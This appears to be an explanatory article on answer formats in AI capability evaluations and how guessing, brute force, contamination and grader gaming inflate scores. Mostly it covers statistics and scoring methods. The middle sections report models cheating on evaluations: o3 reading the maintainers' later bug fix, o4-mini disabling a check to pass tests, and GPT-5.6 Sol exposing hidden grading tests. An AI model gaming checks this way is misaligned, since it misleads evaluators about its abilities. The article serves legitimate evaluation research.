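# Answer formats in AI capability evaluations and their resistance to guessing, brute force and shortcuts

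## What is an answer format, and what counts as a shortcut?

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. The evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, a grader decides whether each response passes, and the score is the share of responses that pass. Developers, governments and independent evaluators use these scores to track how quickly models are improving and to decide how much to rely on them. The grader can be a person, but more often it is a string comparison, a program or a second language model.

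An answer format is the form in which a system must submit its answer, together with the rule for marking it right or wrong. Six formats recur in evaluations of mathematics, cybersecurity and biology. The invented tasks below all concern prime numbers, so the rows differ mainly in format.

| Format | Invented task | What the grader does |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Which of these is prime: 51, 57, 59 or 87? | Compares the chosen option with the stored one |
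| Short numeric or symbolic answer | What fraction of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 are prime? | Compares the response with the stored answer, 1/4 |
| Flag | Split a given number into its two prime factors, use them to unlock a practice file, and hand in the secret string inside. | Compares the submitted string with the stored one |
| Constructed object | Give ten consecutive whole numbers, none of them prime. | Runs a program that tries to factor each number |
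| Written proof | Prove that there are infinitely many primes. | Reads the argument and judges it (a person or a language model) |
| Machine-checked proof | Prove the same theorem in the language of a proof checker such as Lean. | Runs the checker over every step |

Graders compare multiple-choice answers, short answers and flags with a reference answer, the correct answer that the evaluator stored beforehand. In cybersecurity, the flag is usually stored inside a computer system, and the solver submits it as evidence of having broken in. A constructed object needs no reference answer, because a verifier, a program that tests whether a submitted object or proof meets the stated conditions, can check it directly. If the task is to find ten consecutive composite numbers, for example, the verifier accepts both 114 to 123 and 200 to 209.

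*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines grading as deciding whether a response R belongs to A_Q, the set of correct answers to a question Q. If A_Q has only one member, the grader can simply compare strings. In ordinary language, A_Q has too many members to list, because people can phrase the same correct answer in so many ways. Multiple choice avoids this problem by offering one correct answer among several wrong ones and accepting only that one. This changes the task, because the system only has to recognize the correct answer instead of producing it.

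Another workaround is answer matching, in which a language model receives the reference answer and judges whether a free response agrees with it. Matching is usually easier than judging correctness without a reference, though not always. Suppose the task is to draw a network of points and lines that contains a closed loop. Finding a loop is easy, but deciding whether two networks have the same structure can be a hard computation, as Chandak and colleagues point out. Matching would also wrongly reject every correct network that differs from the reference answer.

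### Two kinds of marking error

A false positive is a response that the grader passes even though the system did not use the ability being tested. The answer itself can be right, for example when a system correctly answers a question about primes by picking 59 at random. A false negative is a correct response that the grader marks wrong.

Tightening a format often means that fewer wrong answers pass but more correct ones fail. If the grader for the question about the fraction of primes passes any response that contains "1/4", a system can pass by writing "1/3, 1/4 or 1/5" without choosing an answer. If the evaluator then requires the response to be exactly "1/4", the list fails, but so do the correct answers 25/100, 0.25 and "a quarter". A program that recognises equal values will accept the first two but may still reject "a quarter".

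This trade-off is much older than AI. Frederick Kelly, an American educator, wrote one of the first multiple-choice tests. In one item, pupils had to draw a line around the name of the animal that is useful on a farm: cow, tiger, rat or wolf. According to Davidson, in *A Short History of Standardised Tests*, a pupil who drew the line under "cow" instead of around it got no credit. Kelly had removed the marker's discretion, so the marker could not take into account that the child knew the answer.

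For language models, the larger weakness of multiple choice is in the opposite direction. Chandak and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and compared several ways of marking it against a rule-based check of its free answers. They measured agreement with Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26, and 85% of its errors were false positives, where it marked the model right but the check marked the free answer wrong. Answer matching, in which a language model compares the free answer with a reference answer, scored 0.97, even when the model doing the matching was very small.

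### Five routes to an undeserved pass

A shortcut is any way to pass without doing the work the evaluator meant to test. Five kinds are worth distinguishing because each exploits a different part of the evaluation, and fixing one part can leave the others exploitable.

Blind guessing is more likely to succeed when the answer space, the set of responses that the format allows, is small. The guess rate is the chance that a system without the tested ability passes on one attempt. It is one in four for a random pick among four options and close to zero for a written proof.

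Informed guessing uses clues in the task. The words "what fraction" rule out every number above 1, and a test-taker who knows how people write such questions will favour small denominators. Printed answer options provide more clues. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick answers from the options alone, without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark with ten options per question, where random picking gives 10%. Flags provide very few clues. Models often try to piece one together from words in the prompt, but CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found no successful attempts in the runs it examined.

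Brute force means trying many candidate answers, or searching the answer space by computer, in place of the intended reasoning. For example, a short program that scans upward from 1 will immediately find ten consecutive non-primes. A mathematician would instead note that the numbers from 11! + 2 to 11! + 11 all have small divisors, a method that works for a run of any length. The verifier accepts both answers. Brute force works when the answer space is small enough to search with the computing tools or repeated submissions that the evaluator allows.

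Contamination is access to the answer or to a solution, through training data or during the test. CAISI uses the term "solution contamination" only for access during the test, which can happen even when the tasks are newer than the model. One of its examples comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real past bugs in open-source software. OpenAI's o3 downloaded a later version of the library it was supposed to repair and read how the maintainers had fixed the bug. Cutting the internet connection does not always prevent this, because the project's stored history can contain the later fix. NIST's *Background*, an introduction to this work from the standards agency that houses CAISI, cites a finding by the company Scale AI that performance fell by about 15% when it blocked a website hosting many of the benchmarks.

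Grader gaming is satisfying the marking rule without doing the intended task. It exploits the gap between what the evaluator wants and what the grader can check. On SWE-bench Verified, the evaluator wants a bug fixed, but the grader checks only whether the code passes a set of tests. In one case CAISI found, the task was to fix a built-in check that failed under certain conditions, and OpenAI's o4-mini passed the tests by disabling the check. Such successes were rare on this benchmark. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report successful grader gaming in at least 0.2% of the logs and successful lookups of later code in at least 0.1%. Failed attempts were much more common.

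### Whose intention counts

CAISI calls successful shortcuts of this kind evaluation cheating, which Hamin and Edelman define as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. By this definition, a model can cheat without breaking any rule it was given. CAISI does not try to settle whether the model understood, or should have understood, that a solution was out of bounds. NIST gives two reasons for putting the evaluator's intent first. First, a model that passes by an unintended route may fail where that route is closed, so its score may not predict performance outside the test. Second, comparisons become unfair, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions scores lower than one that does not.

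This seems right for measurement, and CAISI's own records show why. Its instructions for Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, did not forbid models from looking up flags or published solutions online. A definition based on stated rules would have counted passes obtained this way as legitimate, but the score would have been just as misleading.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts more weight on conduct. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, taken to reach the goal by a route that the task should not permit. This includes failed attempts, which don't affect the score. Every model that AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, but AISI staff review transcripts by hand and know of no case in which cheating inflated a published result. The definition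 excludes recalling an answer from training data, because the model has done nothing out of scope, even though a pass obtained that way is worthless as a measurement. AISI's definition is therefore useful for judging whether a model will respect limits, but CAISI's is better for interpreting scores.

Intent is an imperfect standard because evaluators do not always write it down, or write it down correctly. On CVE-Bench, where a model must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software, CAISI had forbidden models to look up any additional information about the flaw. Its staff nevertheless thought it reasonable for a model to download the software's source code and study it, as human researchers do. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the new rules allow the download but also require the model to use the flaw it has been given. Rules need to be strict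 enough to prevent cheating without denying models credit for methods that a competent professional would use.

### Unintended solutions that take skill

Some unintended solutions show more ability than the intended one. A pupil told to add up the numbers from 1 to 100 might notice that they form fifty pairs that each sum to 101, and so avoid the long addition the teacher set. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by ddkang, describes a similar problem, listing both shortcuts and "legitimate paths that our evaluation doesn't capture" among the issues the benchmark had to deal with.

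One possible test is whether the same route to an answer would exist in the real setting that the evaluation represents. CAISI explains contamination by noting that a programmer facing a new bug cannot copy a fix that nobody has written yet. The test does not settle every case. A real attacker can knock a server offline by flooding it with data, but CAISI still fails a model that does this on CVE-Bench, because the benchmark is meant to measure whether the model can exploit one particular flaw.

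The way an evaluator scores shortcuts can greatly change the result, as happened when METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests that would mark it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting such runs as failures, which is METR's normal practice, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because several of the longest tasks then had no data.

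Each choice is a guess about what the model would have done if the loophole had been closed. Breaking into a test suite takes skill with software, but not the skill the task was meant to measure, and a run that used the loophole gives little evidence about whether the model could have solved the task honestly. METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

### Why cheap formats dominate

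Sorting cases like these requires reading long transcripts of what the model did. Expert marking of free answers is slow and expensive for the same reason, because someone has to read them. Multiple-choice answers can be marked without any such reading. Chandak and colleagues argue that multiple choice remains so common in language model evaluation, even in recent benchmarks, because marking it is fast, objective and easy to automate.

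Kelly had similar reasons. According to Davidson, he argued in a dissertation finished in 1914 that marks varied too much from one teacher to another and that marking took too much of teachers' time. Questions with one wholly right answer addressed both complaints. He described the method in *The Journal of Educational Psychology* in February 1916, and most accounts date the format from that year. However, *Lessons From the Past*, a 1992 history by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, notes that the credit eventually went to Arthur Otis, who wrote an intelligence test used in Oakland schools in 1917 and 1918.

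Mass testing spread the format. The US Army tested some 1.7 million men in 1917 and 1918, and schools then adopted mass testing too. According to Hack Education (2015), in 1937 IBM began selling a machine that sensed pencil marks, optical scanners followed in the 1950s, and the patents for both assumed about five options per question. Kelly later warned, as Chandak and colleagues report, that tests built on such questions reduce learning to finding shortcuts.

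Cost is a weaker argument for multiple choice than it was. When Chandak and colleagues ran 17 models on two benchmarks, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, partly because models write longer responses when they are given options. However, old question sets are hard to convert because many questions make sense only with their options in view. After the researchers removed questions without a single clear answer, fewer than half of the originals remained.

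## How often would an evaluated model be right by luck?

Evaluators who keep a guessable format can at least estimate how much of a score is luck. The simplest model splits the items of a test into two groups. The system truly solves a share s of them and passes every one. On the rest it guesses, and each guess succeeds with probability g, the guess rate. The expected score is therefore

score = s + (1 − s)g

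and rearranging gives the standard correction for guessing:

s = (score − g) / (1 − g)

On four-option questions, the chance of guessing correctly, g, is 0.25. If a system scores 40%, the share of questions it can solve, s, is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 20%, so half of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

Recent benchmarks use this correction. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies it question by question because the number of options varies. A right answer to a four-option question scores 1 and a wrong one −1/3, so blind guessing averages zero. *FactoryBench* (2026), which covers industrial machines, uses the correction to put several formats on one scale. A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0 on items made up of true-or-false judgements, where random answers also average 0.5, and 1/3 on four-option questions.

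The score expected from blind guessing depends on the guesser's strategy. One part of CyberSOCEval, a cybersecurity test, asks for every correct option out of six. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) puts the random score at 1.74% if the guesser first picks at random how many options to select, and at 2.9% if it always selects two, the most common number of correct answers.

### Partial knowledge

The correction assumes that people and models either know an answer or guess blindly, but often they do neither. Someone who can rule out two of the four options on every question, and then picks at random, will score 50%. The formula turns this into s = 33%, although that person knew none of the answers. The small model that scored 41% on MMLU-Pro without seeing the questions is a more extreme case. With ten options (g = 0.1), the formula gives it s = 34%.

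Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, relaxes the assumption. In one common version, the probability that a test-taker of ability θ passes an item is

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability, and the lower asymptote c is the pass rate of the weakest test-takers. The equation has the same form as the basic model, with c in place of g, but the fraction that replaces s rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as ability increases. Testers also estimate c from results instead of assuming it is one over the number of options, so a question with an absurd option can have a higher c. Estimating c requires results from many test-takers, including weak ones. Because c is the same for every test-taker, a model that is unusually good at picking up clues from the options will look more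 able than it is.

A more direct way to measure g is to remove the information the task requires. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) did this with RACE, a reading test with four options per question. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96% with the passage and 67% without it. Correcting the 96% with g = 0.25 gives 95%, but using the measured g = 0.67 gives 89%. Some of the 67% may come from memory of a well-known test, but the correction should remove that too.

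### What repeated attempts add

If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability g, all of them fail with probability (1 − g)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − g)^k. When g is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% over 10 attempts and 63% over 100. A system that picks uniformly among 1,000 integers has a 64% chance of picking the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts.

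Many evaluators report pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts is right. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on probability problems. Within 8,192 attempts per problem, the model gave the right answer to every problem at least once. But the test set contained only 30 different answers, and guessing at random among them would give a 99% chance of getting any given problem right within 136 attempts.

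Estimating pass@k by putting a measured success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased result, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) demonstrates by simulation. The formula's curve flattens as p rises, so errors in p make the estimate too low on average. The standard remedy is to run n attempts, with n larger than k, count the c successes, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one success: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

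*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k, the number of attempts, between 2 and 32 so that the measure does not reward repeated guessing. But no single range can suit every format. Two blind attempts at a four-option question include a correct answer 44% of the time, and 32 attempts with a 1% chance each include one 28% of the time.

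The growth of pass@k can help separate luck from ability. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) sets a ceiling of 1% on the chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on these problems. GPT-5 scored 29% on a single run and solved 46% of the problems at least once, a gain of 17 percentage points. Guessing at the full 1% rate could have produced a gain that large, since it would have added about 19 points over the 31 further runs. But with a constant guess rate, each doubling of the number of runs would have added more than the last, from under 1 point at first to about 9 at the end. GPT-5's gains per doubling instead shrank from 5.4 points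 to 1.5.

Epoch AI also ran ten unsolved problems another 100 times each and got no correct answers. If 1% of guesses were right, those 1,000 attempts should have produced about ten correct answers. Guessing therefore probably explains little of the gain, although a few of the problems solved early could still have been easy to guess. HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports a later best score of 50%, by GPT-5.4 Pro.

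An evaluator can also reduce the effect of lucky guesses by requiring several successes on the same problem. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that the chance of ten correct blind guesses in a row among five options is about one in ten million. Dragoi and colleagues propose counting a problem as solved only if at least a chosen share of attempts succeed. On five kinds of mathematics problem, the untrained version of their model solved 15% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1% in at least four fifths. Requiring repeated success works when the guesses are independent. A system that always picks the longest option will choose the same answer on every attempt, so it will still pass whenever that answer is correct.

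Reporting only the best of several complete runs also increases the effect of luck. On 100 four-option questions, a blind guesser scores 25% on average, but the best of ten blind guessers averages about 32%. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) therefore recommends comparing the best run with the expected best of the same number of random runs.

### Attempts with feedback

All these calculations assume that no attempt depends on the result of an earlier one. Four independent guesses at a four-option question succeed 68% of the time, but a system that learns which guesses were wrong can rule them out and will always succeed within four. More detailed feedback makes guessing even easier. If each reply shows whether the guess was too high or too low, ten attempts are enough to find any integer from 1 to 1,000, because each one halves the remaining range.

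A system that must submit one final answer without feedback benefits from extra guesses only if it can recognise the right one. Pass@k removes this requirement because the evaluator identifies the correct answer. A high pass@k is therefore relevant to uses where something outside the model can easily test each answer, and much less relevant to uses where a person has to trust the first one.

### How many passes are genuine?

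Bayes' rule gives the share of passes that come from items the system truly solved:

genuine share = s / (s + (1 − s)g)

| Share of items truly solved | g = 1% | g = 10% | g = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 91% | 80% |
| 10% | 92% | 53% | 31% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 4% |

The harder a test is for a model, the lower the guess rate an evaluator can tolerate. If the model truly solves 1% of items, a 1% guess rate makes about half of its passes false. Allowing many attempts has the same effect as choosing a format that is easier to guess. If the model truly solves 10% of items and the guess rate is 1% per attempt, the share of its passes that are genuine falls from 92% with one attempt to 15% with 100.

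Low scores on very hard tests deserve particular suspicion because lucky guesses can make up a large share of them. When FrontierMath appeared, no model that Besiroglu and colleagues tested solved more than 2% of it. If every problem had carried a 1% chance of being guessed, the maximum the test allowed, only half of the passes in a 2% score would have been genuine, compared with 99% in a 50% score. On 300 such problems, a system that could solve none of them would still score 2% or more about one time in twelve. Most of the problems were presumably much harder to guess than that, but the first few passes on a new test often attract attention, even though a low score is the weakest evidence that passes are genuine.

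### Why the size of the answer space is the wrong measure

The number of possible answers does not by itself show how often a model would guess correctly. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an account by a contributor to FrontierMath, each answer had to be one exact number of at least about 20 digits. There are 9 × 10^19 numbers with exactly 20 digits, so a blind guess would almost certainly be wrong.

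However, most guessers have some information about the answer. Suppose a problem asks for the number of arrangements of 64 objects under some rule, and working out the cases of one, two and three objects by hand gives 2, 4 and 8. The obvious guess is 2^64, which has 20 digits, and a guesser might reasonably put most of its probability on it, even though such patterns can mislead. For example, lines joining points on a circle divide it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but at most 31 for six.

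The chance of being right by luck depends on the probability q that an informed guesser assigns to the right answer. The effective size of the answer space is 1/q, whatever its nominal size. If q is 1/8, a 20-digit answer is no harder to guess than the answer to an eight-option question. In *Proof or Bluff* (van Doorn and Buzzard, 2025), which discusses how models handle proofs and numerical answers, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard argued that making an educated guess at a number is far easier than deriving it rigorously. Models have improved enormously since then, but his argument concerns the answer format, and better models should also be better at educated guesses.

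*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) rates benchmarks with a rubric that covers both random guessing and "semi-informed" guessing from surface features. Under the rubric, guessing becomes a moderate problem when its expected pass rate reaches 10%. That threshold is too generous for a hard test, because if a model truly solves 10% of items and guesses on the rest, nearly half of its passes would be false. The rubric also lists floating-point answers as an example of a format that is almost impossible to guess, which is true only if the value is hard to anticipate.

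Brute force is a shortcut when searching for the answer takes less time than solving the task as intended. If there are N equally likely candidates and testing one takes time t, finding the right one takes about Nt/2 on average. A random string of 16 hexadecimal characters has 2^64 possible values, so at a billion tests a second the average search would take about 290 years. If a clue reveals six of the characters, the average search takes about nine minutes.

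A limit on submissions also limits the search for a stored number, because only the grader can confirm a guess. It doesn't limit the search for a constructed object, because the conditions are public and a system can check candidates on its own computer. Problems that ask for such objects must therefore be hard to solve by brute force even with unlimited checks. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of unsolved problems whose answers are objects that a program can feasibly check but brute-force search cannot feasibly find.

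### Scoring rules that discourage guessing

Under ordinary right-or-wrong marking, a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, so a guess with any chance of being right is worthwhile. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular AI benchmarks and found that nine used this marking and gave no credit for "I don't know". *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) argues that training a model with rewards only for correct answers can also encourage guessing, and adds a penalty based on the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome.

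The general rule for when to answer is short. If a right answer earns R, a wrong one W and no answer A, then answering with confidence p pays when pR + (1 − p)W is greater than A, which means when

p > (A − W) / (R − W)

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) credits this threshold to Chow and applies it to language models. The table gives the threshold for four marking rules.

| Marking rule | Effect of a wrong answer | Answering pays above a confidence of | What else affects the score |
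|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | None | 0 | Willingness to guess |
| Negative marking, n options | −1/(n − 1) | 1/n | Use of partial knowledge |
| Stated confidence target t | −t/(1 − t) | t | Judgement of one's own reliability |
| Zero for the whole test | Loss of all points | m/(m + 1), with m other answers submitted | Consistency, caution and errors in the reference answers |

Negative marking applies the same correction for guessing by deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer to a four-option question. A system that gets 40% right and 60% wrong scores 0.40 − 0.60/3, which is again 20%. A blind guess is then worth zero on average, but a guess after ruling out one wrong option is worth 1/9 of a point, so a test-taker who can rule one out should still guess. In practice, the penalty may have little effect on how models rank. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried six alternative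 scoring schemes on 31 models and found that negative marking produced much the same ranking as plain accuracy. GPT-5 models rarely declined to answer, while Command-R+ often did.

To deter better-informed guesses, the penalty has to be larger. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The deduction is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Several human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks.

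The evaluator also has to decide what counts as declining to answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) compared two scores for open models, one of which looked for a phrase such as "I don't know" in the first sentence. For OLMo 3 Final at a 75% target, the way abstentions were recognised accounted for a difference of 0.27, on a scale where never answering earns 0 and a perfect test earns 1. Even a perfect rule would sort answers by confidence, not by how the system reached them. For example, a system that extrapolates 2^64 from the first three cases and is 95% sure of it should submit it at a 90% target.

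Other schemes reward self-knowledge more directly but do less to stop guessing. *Check The Scoreboard* tested confidence-based marking, in which the model attaches a confidence level to each answer. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 points at levels 1, 2 and 3, and a wrong answer earns 0, −2 or −6. Level 2 is the best choice when the model's confidence is between 2/3 and 4/5, and level 3 is best above that, but a blind guess at level 1 loses no points. Another scheme lets the model keep answering until it is right, with fewer points for each extra attempt. Of the schemes tested, scores under this one best predicted which models users prefer, perhaps because it rewards models that adapt to correction. But a model that guesses blindly will average half marks if it may try every option.

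The harshest proposal is to give zero for the whole test if any submitted answer is wrong. If a system is already submitting m answers, one more raises its total from m to m + 1 if right and reduces it to zero if wrong. The extra answer is therefore worth submitting only if its probability of being right, p, is greater than m/(m + 1). This threshold is 90% with nine other answers and 99% with 99. A system that can't solve any of the questions should guess exactly once, since it would otherwise score zero. It is very unlikely to score highly by luck, because the chance of guessing ten four-option questions correctly is about one in a million. Hugging Face's *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science* uses a milder version in a card game where models must work out a secret rule. A model loses 2 points for each wrong guess, and the round ends if its score reaches zero.

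When one wrong answer zeroes the whole test, it hides everything else a system can do. A system that is 99% reliable on each of 100 items, and answers them all, gets full marks 37% of the time and zero otherwise. Mistakes by the evaluator have the same effect. Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in about one in 20 of the FrontierMath problems they reviewed a second time. If each of those errors had made the reference answer wrong, a flawless mathematician who answered 100 such problems would have scored zero more than 99% of the time.

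## Can multiple-choice questions be made hard to guess?

Penalties for wrong answers can reduce the average gain from blind guessing to zero, but they don't remove clues in the options. The wrong options, which test designers call distractors, often differ from the right answer in ways unrelated to the subject. A system that detects these differences can pass without knowing the answers.

Part of the weakness lies in the task itself. Chandak and colleagues point out that a multiple-choice question has one option that is guaranteed to be right, so the system only has to find the best one on the list. Judging a single proposed answer without that guarantee is harder. Anyone who can do it reliably can also answer multiple-choice questions by checking each option in turn, but the reverse is not true. For example, someone asked which of 51, 57, 59 and 87 is prime can notice that the other three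 are divisible by 3 and pick 59 without checking it.

Producing an answer from the question alone is usually harder than picking one from a list of options. On MMLU-Pro and MATH, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters seemed close to the maximum score when they were given options. Without options, even models with 32 billion parameters got about 60% right.

### Clues in the options

The simplest clue is an option that does not belong with the others. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the options without the question. One question asked which of these could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the four options and correctly chose the car engine, because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced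 the car engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

Length and style also help a guesser. In a biology question from MMLU-Pro, the right option lists six parts of a cell and each of the nine wrong ones three. In a physics question from the same benchmark, nine options carry the unit J/K and the right answer is 0 with no unit. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) measured such cues on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A simple statistical classifier used only six features of each answer, such as its length, how much hedging it contained and whether it opened with a negation. It told true answers from false ones 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. A quarter of the true answers opened with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

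The original TruthfulQA options had a different problem. The benchmark's creators first meant models to answer freely, and *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* explains that they wrote many reference answers as paraphrases of one another to cover different wordings. When people later showed models all the answers as a list, the paraphrases became a clue. For example, the options for what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about include both smoking weed and smoking marijuana. Only one option can be right, so a test-taker can rule out both. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that simple rules of this kind could reach 79.6% with the question hidden. The creators responded with the two-option version.

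A test-taker that sees both the question and the options can use the options to check its work, a check that isn't available outside a test. The physics question above asks for the total change in entropy when a gas slowly doubles in volume at constant temperature. Asked without options, Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.89 J/K, which is the change in the gas alone and leaves out the equal and opposite change in its surroundings. The options don't include 2.89, so seeing them would reveal the mistake.

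### How much the options reveal

Chandak and colleagues ran their options-only test on several benchmarks, training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on one part of each benchmark and testing it on another. The last column of the table converts the model's accuracy into the number of options at which random guessing would be equally accurate.

| Benchmark | Options per question | Accuracy of a blind guess | Accuracy from options alone | Equivalent number of options |
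|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 4 | 25% | 39% | 2.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10 | 10% | 41% | 2.4 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 10% | 34% | 2.9 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10% | 51% | 2.0 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 1.2 |
| GoldenSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 4 | 25% | 93% | 1.1 |

The ten options of MMLU-Pro were slightly easier for this classifier to guess from than the four of MMLU. An extra option makes guessing harder only if a guesser might take it for the right answer. The language model GPT-4 Turbo wrote MMLU-Pro's additional distractors, and a classifier that has seen enof them can learn to recognise them. The problem seems to get worse when a language model writes every option. The classifier scored 61% on a version of MMLU in which a model had generated both the questions and the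 options.

Machine-written distractors can also turn out to be correct answers. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check questions against 19 rules that educators follow. The share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%. In one MMLU-Pro question about how much an atomic number changes, the answer is "zero", but "does not change" is counted as wrong. Such a question lowers scores without testing anything, so a fall in accuracy does not prove that the new options are better.

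The extra options are more of an obstacle for models without this special training. Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues just prompted it to choose from the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) also used prompting alone. In that study, most models did worse on MMLU-Pro's options than on MMLU's, after adjusting for the different odds of a blind guess. However, reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, got more out of MMLU-Pro's options than other models got out of MMLU's. The extra options therefore offer less protection as models improve, and probably even less against a model trained on many similar questions.

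Removing the worst questions helps with the cues that an evaluator knows about, but it can leave others in place. *Judging by the Cover* describes a program that deletes questions until the six style features are almost useless for guessing the answers. It kept 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 69% to 52%. GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of an older benchmark, HellaSwag, and its creators had checked that models prompted without the question did worse on it. Yet the classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained did better on GoldenSwag, scoring 93% compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

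### Do models use the shortcut?

A high score from the options alone shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a particular model used it, because a model that also sees the question may know the answer. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built a set of 820 questions designed to expose models that rely too heavily on the options. None of the 12 models they tested appeared to do so when it also had the question.

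A model that sees only the options may infer the question rather than just spot the odd one out. Given Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, it might work out that the question is about recycling and choose the can. *BenchMarker* tries to separate this from shallower guessing. Three models see only the options, choose an answer by majority vote and then guess the question. The tool counts a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question is wrong. On TruthfulQA, the three models answered 83% of questions correctly without seeing them, but only 6% met this definition of a shortcut.

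The 6% may be too low. *BenchMarker* also found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions word for word, or nearly so, on the internet. A model that remembers one of these questions from its training data could recognise it from the options, state it correctly and recall the answer. The tool would not count that as a shortcut, even though the model did no reasoning.

Raman and colleagues found stronger evidence that models use the options by testing 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options. They compared each model's multiple-choice score with the score it would get by answering freely and guessing blindly whenever it was wrong. A model that gets 60% right without options should get 70% with four options, because blind guessing would add a quarter of the remaining 40%. If it scores 90%, the other 20 points must come from something in the options.

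Nearly every model beat the score expected from blind guessing, and models above about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with options than without. Choosing the option closest to a wrong result explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model needed the options to succeed. Some of the gap between formats may come from the marking, because the program that checked the free answers may have rejected correct ones it could not parse. Models do benefit from reading the question and the options together, which is compatible with the earlier study, where models did not seem to rely on clues that work without the question.

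### Repairs that keep the options

When Chandak and colleagues compared marking methods on the hardest MATH problems, they included several repairs. Their measure of agreement with the rule-based check, Scott's π, corrects for chance as follows:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of responses on which two graders agree. P_e is the agreement expected by chance, m² + (1 − m)², where m is the average of the shares that the two graders mark right. Correcting for chance matters because even a useless grader can often agree with the truth. If a model gets 70% of questions right, a grader that passes every response will agree with the truth 70% of the time, but its π is −0.18.

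| Method | What the evaluated model receives | Scott's π |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing likelihoods | The question, with the evaluator calculating how probable the model finds each option | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | The question and all the options | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately | The question and one option at a time | 0.43 |
| A language model as judge, without the reference answer | The question | 0.72 |
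| Answer matching | The question | 0.97 |

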